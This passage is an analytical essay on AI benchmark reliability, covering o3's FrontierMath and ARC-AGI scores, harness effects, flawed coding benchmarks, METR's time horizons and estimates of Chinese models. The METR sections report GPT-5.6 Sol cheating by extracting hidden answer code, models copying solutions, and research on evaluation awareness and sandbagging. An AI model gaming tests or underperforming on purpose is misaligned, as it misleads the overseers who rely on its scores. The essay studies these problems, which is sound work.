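The evidence for a different harness is only indirect. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, describes a similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported 32% when o3-mini could use a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI was already selling o3-mini, so that gap is less likely to come from an unreleased version, and the set-up probably mattered a good deal.

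OpenAI may have used a November 2024 set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a February 2025 set of 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the newer set kept all 180 problems and o3 solved the same 45 but none of the 110 additions, it would still have scored 15.5%. A harder set could therefore explain only part of the drop, unless Epoch AI had removed or rewritten many of the original problems.

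Luck can't explain the gap either. A score of 25% on 180 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, and even choosing the best of ten runs would add only about 5 points.

So 25% was much too high an estimate of the product's score. Working out how much each cause contributed to the 15-point difference would require rerunning the December model in Epoch AI's harness, first with the original amount of compute and then with less, and only OpenAI has that model.

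### Who owned the test

Many people suspected a simpler explanation because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The funding became public on the same day as the o3 score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a planned holdout set. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was funding them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work.

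FrontierMath's problems were kept unpublished so that the answers wouldn't end up in training data by accident, but this doesn't stop a company that already has the answers from training on them. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept to the agreement, but outsiders cannot check.

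The holdout set was meant to provide that check. OpenAI would get the questions for its 50 problems but not the solutions. A model that had learned the solutions OpenAI did have would do noticeably worse on these 50 than on the rest. But the set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the result but could not vouch for it until his team had run its own test.

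A holdout set of fifty problems can reveal cheating only if it raised the score a lot. Suppose a model's real ability is 12.5% and leaked answers double its score to 25%. It would solve about six of the holdout problems, while a model whose real ability is 25% would solve twelve or thirteen. Chance alone moves such results by about three problems, so the test would usually raise suspicion. If the leak had added only five points, the expected difference would be two or three problems, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck.

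A holdout set also doesn't account for how much computing a developer uses or which version it tests. OpenAI could have passed the check and still released a model to customers that scored 10%.

### The same two versions on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 allows a cleaner comparison because ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 itself. In each of the benchmark's puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Both rounds of testing used a set of 100 private tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the December results.

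| Version of o3 | Effort per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December preview | 1,024 samples, about $4,560 | 87.5% |
| December preview | 6 samples, about $26 | 75.7% |
| Released, April 2025 | medium setting | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | low setting | 41% |

The released model did much worse, and this time a change of problems can't be the reason. It used less computing, which explains part of the drop but probably not all of it. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and it told ARC Prize that it had not trained the released model directly on them. Training on those puzzles was within the rules, since ARC Prize publishes them for that purpose and scores models on others. But ARC Prize had no version of the preview without that training to compare, so it couldn't say how much the training contributed to the 75.7% score.

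Returns on extra computing also diminished quickly. Using 172 times as much cut the preview's failures from about 24 in 100 to about 12. Spending $456,000 on a hundred puzzles would therefore get noticeably better results than spending $2,600, though paying a person to solve them would cost about $500.

ARC Prize also tested the released model at its highest setting, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right. If the missing answers count as wrong, as they did at the medium setting, the score is 30%. ARC Prize published neither figure as an official result, because the tasks the model answered first tended to be easier. Reporting only the 82% could have made the released model seem nearly as good as the preview.

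### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the same day.

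The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
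| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Its best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July, OpenAI had explained why memory matters so much. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly in ARC Prize's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

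This argument is good, even though OpenAI gains from it. OpenAI trains and sells its models to work with these memory features, so the Standard harness understates what a customer can get. The 99.9% is a fair measure of how Astra performs on these games with its usual memory. But someone who builds a product without those features will get a weaker system. Nearly every adapter score is also close to the ceiling, so the benchmark can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

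ARC Prize also ran Astra in another harness that let it write and run code, and the model built its own maze solvers and planning tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. The earlier score therefore can't have been the model's "true capability". Outsiders can't know how much a better harness would raise a score until someone builds it.

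Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with a footnote saying that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness. TNW repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage and later corrected it. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement over Sol's 7.8%. But about 37 of the 92 points between them in OpenAI's table come from the change of harness.

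### Leaked answers and broken questions

Even when everyone uses the same harness, the questions may be faulty or the model may have seen the answers. OpenAI found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that companies had widely used to advertise their coding models. Each task asks the model to fix a real bug reported in an open-source project, and the fix counts only if it passes tests the model can't see.

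For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers judged 59.4% of these tasks materially flawed. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, in one case a function named "get_annotation", so a program that fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail.

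These flaws push scores down. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, so a model that failed those but solved the rest of the benchmark would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Slow progress near that level could easily lead observers to conclude that the models had stopped improving.

Leaked answers raise scores. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got each of them to reproduce details of tasks or their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which are worth about 6 points. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task did not specify but that the project had added in a later version. A model that has seen the original fix can also pass faulty tests that would reject other correct solutions.

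In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Roughly a quarter of the tasks had faults that could make a correct solution fail, while others had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. If all the tasks in the first group had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 76%, yet the best had reached 80.3%. Models were evidently passing some of them, either by guessing what the tests checked or by knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

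FrontierMath had faulty problems too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors had therefore lowered scores on balance. Both o3 scores came from older versions, so 25% and 10% may each understate its mathematical ability, but this doesn't remove the gap between them.

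Outside evaluators also change their methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that the group significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Someone who fits a trend to scores from before and after that date could mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

### Did OpenAI exaggerate?

The case against developers is fairly strong on how they present their scores. OpenAI's launch page for Astra says that each score is the maximum at any effort level. The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, matching ARC Prize's run at maximum effort, but OpenAI published the 99.9% from the high setting. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that other numbers kept changing too. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest part of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to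 78% and then to 83%. That part has only 41 private problems, so the initial drop represents four problems.

Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers look better, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimate of the model people could use. Some of the changes worked against OpenAI. It raised two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark, and it doubled Sol's score on a cyber test, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. That Sol score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, the same problem as with o3. The launch table also included an outside index on which Astra scored just above Sol and below three Anthropic models.

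Meta's case looks worse. In 2025 it denied boosting Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

The best defence of OpenAI is that a developer's higher figure may more accurately reflect what its technology can do at full effort. The ARC Prize results support this for o3, since that outside organisation confirmed that the December model, with enough computing, was far better than the one OpenAI later sold. An outsider who had seen only the April scores would have underestimated what OpenAI had in-house four months earlier, and for someone worried about determined attackers, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

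A full-effort score is useful only if readers know what the effort involved. For ARC-AGI, they know the number of samples, the approximate cost, that the model trained on public puzzles, and that ARC Prize ran the test. For FrontierMath, they have only OpenAI's own report of the score and the phrase "aggressive test-time compute". The December model may well have been capable of 25%, but Epoch AI retested a different model, so its result could neither confirm nor refute that figure.

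## METR's time-horizon estimates and the models outsiders cannot test

METR's time-horizon chart may be the most closely watched outside estimate in AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying it for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. METR has about 30 staff and gets most of its money from philanthropies. AI companies don't pay it, but they give it computing credits in exchange for help testing their models.

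### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR first times people on these tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in four hours and another in nine, the task counts as six hours long, because six is the square root of four times nine.

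METR then puts the model in a harness and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. It scores the model on a separate, larger group, so that a set-up that happens to suit the practice tasks can't inflate the results. It runs the model six times on each task.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

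where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h divided by 4^(1/b).

Naam reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. If its 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, b would be 1, and the model would succeed on 67% of 8-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

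Those percentages are averages over very different tasks. For example, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR included, and METR (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

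### Mythos Preview and the test ceiling

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others.

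METR's suite was already too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything longer. To see roughly why, suppose all 31 long tasks take 12 hours and b is 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 18 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve 22 or 23. Luck in the choice of tasks would move either count by nearly three, so the two models might get similar scores.

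Outsiders had already tried to estimate Mythos Preview's time horizon. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared general capability scores with METR's horizons for earlier models and predicted 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, added the progress it saw in Mythos Preview's other results, and predicted 87 hours. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with both.

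The second forecast also cited Anthropic's finding that the model had completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. That is weak evidence for such a long horizon, because on the curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete at least two of three 40-hour tasks about one time in five.

The test ceiling leads to underestimates if people drop the words "at least". An analyst who plots both Mythos Preview and later models at 16 hours will see progress stop, even if the models are still improving beyond what the test can measure.

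Errors in the human completion times can make a model's time horizon too long or too short. If METR estimates that a task takes 20 hours and a person could do it in 10, the model gets credit for a longer task than it completed. Counting only successful human attempts probably has the opposite effect, since the people who failed would have needed longer.

METR published a new version of its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, though their lengths are again estimates. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports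 that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

If that second-hand figure is right, it fits the earlier trend. A time horizon that started at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubled every four months would reach about 40 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. The old ceiling would have hidden steady growth rather than a sudden jump.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

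METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different time-horizon estimates. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness.

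| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, entirely because of a scoring rule. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals a year and a half of progress.

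Counting cheating as failure probably makes the estimate too low. When a model takes a shortcut, nobody learns whether it could have done the task properly, and on some tasks it presumably could have. But any cheating that METR's reviewers miss counts as success, which makes the estimate too high.

Counting all cheating as success is clearly worse. A model that finds the answer to a week-long programming task in a hidden file has shown some skill at finding files, but not that it can do a week of programming. That skill still matters to anyone worried about what an AI agent might do inside a computer network, but it is a separate capability and needs its own tests.

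Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. If the model mostly cheated when a task was too hard for it, the remaining tasks were the easier ones, and the 71-hour estimate is too high. ARC Prize had a similar problem with the puzzles that o3 left unanswered. METR's remaining data also gave a very imprecise estimate, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

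METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. A ranking of companies by that number would depend heavily on how often their models cheat. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect the rate of cheating, so another tester could get a different horizon from the same model.

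### What METR had to take on trust

OpenAI gave METR good access by industry standards. METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual restrictions and so could keep refusals from lowering the score. OpenAI also provided the model's raw reasoning, instructions for its own harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

A model's raw reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat, so a tester who sees only the final answers will probably miss more cheating and overestimate the model's time horizon.

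Limited testing time, by contrast, tends to lower the estimate. METR says that a time-horizon test typically takes at least one to two weeks, including finding a suitable harness, rerunning tasks after breakdowns and having several people review suspected cheating. If a developer allowed only a few days, METR would have to skip some of this work, and skipping the work on the harness would tend to make the score too low. Limits on how long each run can last and how much text the model can process may also lower the score, although METR checks whether those limits were high enough.

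Without a usable time horizon, METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The scores and the trend are both reasonable evidence, but neither is a good substitute for a test. The scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing. The trend can show what a new model is probably like, but the main reason to test it is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

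OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says the understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

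### When the model recognises a test

All of these methods assume that the model is trying, but a model that recognises a test could sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the experiment doesn't show whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

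A second experiment, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), studied underperformance itself. One team trained five models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Better prompting did not reliably restore the lost performance, but a little extra training did, even with only one correct example of the task.

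The result is a reason for developers to let testers retrain a model, which testers usually can't do with the strongest ones. The researchers deliberately trained theirs to sandbag, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary models do.

In the Sol evaluation, METR saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. Later models seem to show more of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. He also notes that scores on some biological tests had fallen slightly, and worries about sandbagging. A small drop could just as easily be chance or a side effect of training, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

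METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to hide it. This worry is sensible, but it makes good behaviour very hard to interpret. METR thinks outsiders can't settle the matter with a conventional pre-release test and would need deep access to the developer's systems.

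### Models that stay inside the company

METR tests some models before release, but it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It also skips some releases because it lacks staff time. In early September 2026, its time-horizon chart had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

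Outsiders sometimes know about a stronger model but can't test it. This lasted four months with o3, and anyone who relied on the December scores expected too much of the released model.

OpenAI's Olympiad model had the opposite effect. It achieved a gold-medal result in July 2025, but OpenAI released a different model, GPT-5, the next month. At the end of August, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that the Olympiad model would stay in-house for months more. Meanwhile, people who took GPT-5 as OpenAI's best model underestimated what the company's models could do in mathematics.

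For about a month, outsiders could only guess at Mythos Preview's time horizon. Donahue published his estimate on 7 April 2026, and METR added the model to its chart on 8 May. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for longer than that. Charnock and colleagues quote the company's statement that it was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which gives no date. The time between announcement and release is therefore only part of the delay. The delay is better documented for GPT-4, which was released seven months after its training ended.

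AI Frontiers expects companies to hold models back for longer as they become more useful for AI research. A company that sells such a model also gives its competitors a better research assistant.

METR has tried to account for unreleased models. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reasoned that AI research could become automated before any public release, so it extended its risk assessment to models that might exist within the next six months. It extrapolated the trend and assumed no sharp break. This accounts for an ordinary delay in release but not for a sharp break, which would matter most.

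Hidden models also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. In 2026, METR's investigators at Anthropic saw test scores for three internal models that were better than anything public, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). With newer internal models included, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) contrasts this with the figure of 1.7 in a recent Anthropic safety report.

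In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, and that the internal models rule this explanation out. They do make it less likely, but the 95% interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the change from 1.7 is well within the margin of error. Infobae also reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent period look faster by comparison.

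### What a long horizon means for real work

Test ceilings and hidden models make outsiders underestimate AI, but METR warns that its time horizon can also lead them to overestimate AI's practical value. Its human testers come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time. The tasks are also unusually tidy, and AI did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

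Naam's figures from inside two companies show how large the difference could be. He estimates that the time horizon for real work at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

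Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. The four hours that Naam reads off METR's chart for Mythos Preview is 27 times the Google figure and 15 times the OpenAI one. Naam also mentions an estimate that experts in a field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If so, the testers' lack of background knowledge would explain most of the remaining gap, leaving a factor of about 1.5 to 3 for messier work and differences between the models. Anyone who reads "four hours" as half of an experienced employee's working day would still greatly overestimate what the model can do.

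The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also tested AI on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 of effort on each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an entry that people had already optimised heavily. At the human rate, that money should buy a gain of about 4%. The best model, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and two older models made no gains that METR could confirm. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

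In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are artificial and that the people whose completion times set the task lengths are a small, biased sample. These are good reasons to distrust the horizon estimates in hours but weaker reasons to distrust the trend, because a mistake that doubled every task's length would double every model's horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. The trend would mislead if models were improving much faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

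METR's November update gives some evidence that this is happening, or at least that models are still well behind on messy work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its own staff judged none of them useful.

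## Estimates of Chinese AI developers

Intelligence agencies, government testers and benchmark groups estimate how good Chinese AI is. They usually have access to the models, because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download and run. But outsiders mostly can't see how a company made its model, and the most famous dispute about this concerned the cost.

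### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this from 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips the report describes, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many people took the $5.6 million as the cost of competing with OpenAI, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day.

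DeepSeek had not claimed that. Its report said that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. It predated R1's extra training, which DeepSeek later said in a *Nature* paper had cost $294,000.

Outsiders can partly check the claim. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses on that token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

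6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI (2026) lists the same figure and labels it "Confident". The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for the main stage of training would allow about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. To reach the listed figure, the run needed to average about 35% of that speed, which is ordinary.

DeepSeek's figure is plausible, and I think the company probably reported it honestly. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the token count and chip-hours come only from DeepSeek, and a company that wanted to hide half its training could have halved both numbers.

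Estimates of DeepSeek's total resources were much further apart. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Alexandr Wang, who ran the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred from China, but gave no evidence. That June an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, and Nvidia replied that its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s, but neither published their evidence.

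DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000, since DeepSeek was describing one training run and SemiAnalysis the company's whole stock. Wang claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but SemiAnalysis thought 30,000 of its 50,000 chips were H20s, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so on SemiAnalysis's breakdown DeepSeek had the computing speed of roughly 25,000 H100s, half of Wang's figure.

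Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fairer comparison at the time. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's V3 was several times cheaper, about what the usual fall in costs would predict. Amodei was arguing for export controls on chips, and outsiders can't check his figure either. Outsiders knew more about V3's training compute than about Sonnet's. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Sonnet, 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, "Speculative".

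### Three measurements of the gap

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. CAISI did not convert this gap into an estimate of how many months DeepSeek was behind. In December, it called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

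The estimate in months came on 1 May 2026, when CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and a method borrowed from school exams. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI fits θ and δ to all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed close to the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

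Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model on its index, which combines many benchmarks, and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. In a separate comparison of countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

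Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only the cyber skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten runs at a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline estimate was therefore that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

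That range overstates DeepSeek's capabilities. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

| Source | What it compared | Tests | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 9 benchmarks, some not public | about 8 |
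| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | Index of many benchmarks | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models | Same index | 7 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 |

### Why the gaps differ

DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly because they chose different tests. DeepSeek's report, which used benchmarks the company selected, put V4 Pro level with models about two months old. CAISI's results support this in mathematics, where V4 Pro beat the 11-week-old Opus 4.6 on all three tests. But V4 Pro scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private. On ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test with hidden questions, it scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%. CAISI weights its five subjects equally, and its estimate of the gap would shrink if mathematics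 counted for more.

Random error matters little by comparison. If GPT-5 has the same score as V4 Pro, 800 points, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks of progress.

*How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same split on a larger scale. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, and the results for Chinese open models alone were nearly the same. This is probably because developers of open models tune them harder to public tests or fail to keep the questions out of the training data. Part of the difference may instead come from how the models are hosted. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developer's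 own service and run the model through another company, whose set-up may make it slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on chips it rented, and it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It still found that the model was eight months behind.

Epoch AI's rule also makes the estimated gap shorter. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of resampled sets of scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with an index score of 151.6. That was above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score is 148.4 to 159.3, so under the rule it can count as having caught up with newer models too. Noisier scores therefore make the gap look smaller. When Epoch AI required the open model's score itself to be higher, the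 estimated gap grew from four months to six.

Estimates also depend on when the gap is measured. It is smallest on the day a new Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the reaction to Kimi K3 in July, after months in which American leaders "took comfort" in estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An average over many days, like Epoch AI's, is much less sensitive to timing than an estimate made on launch day.

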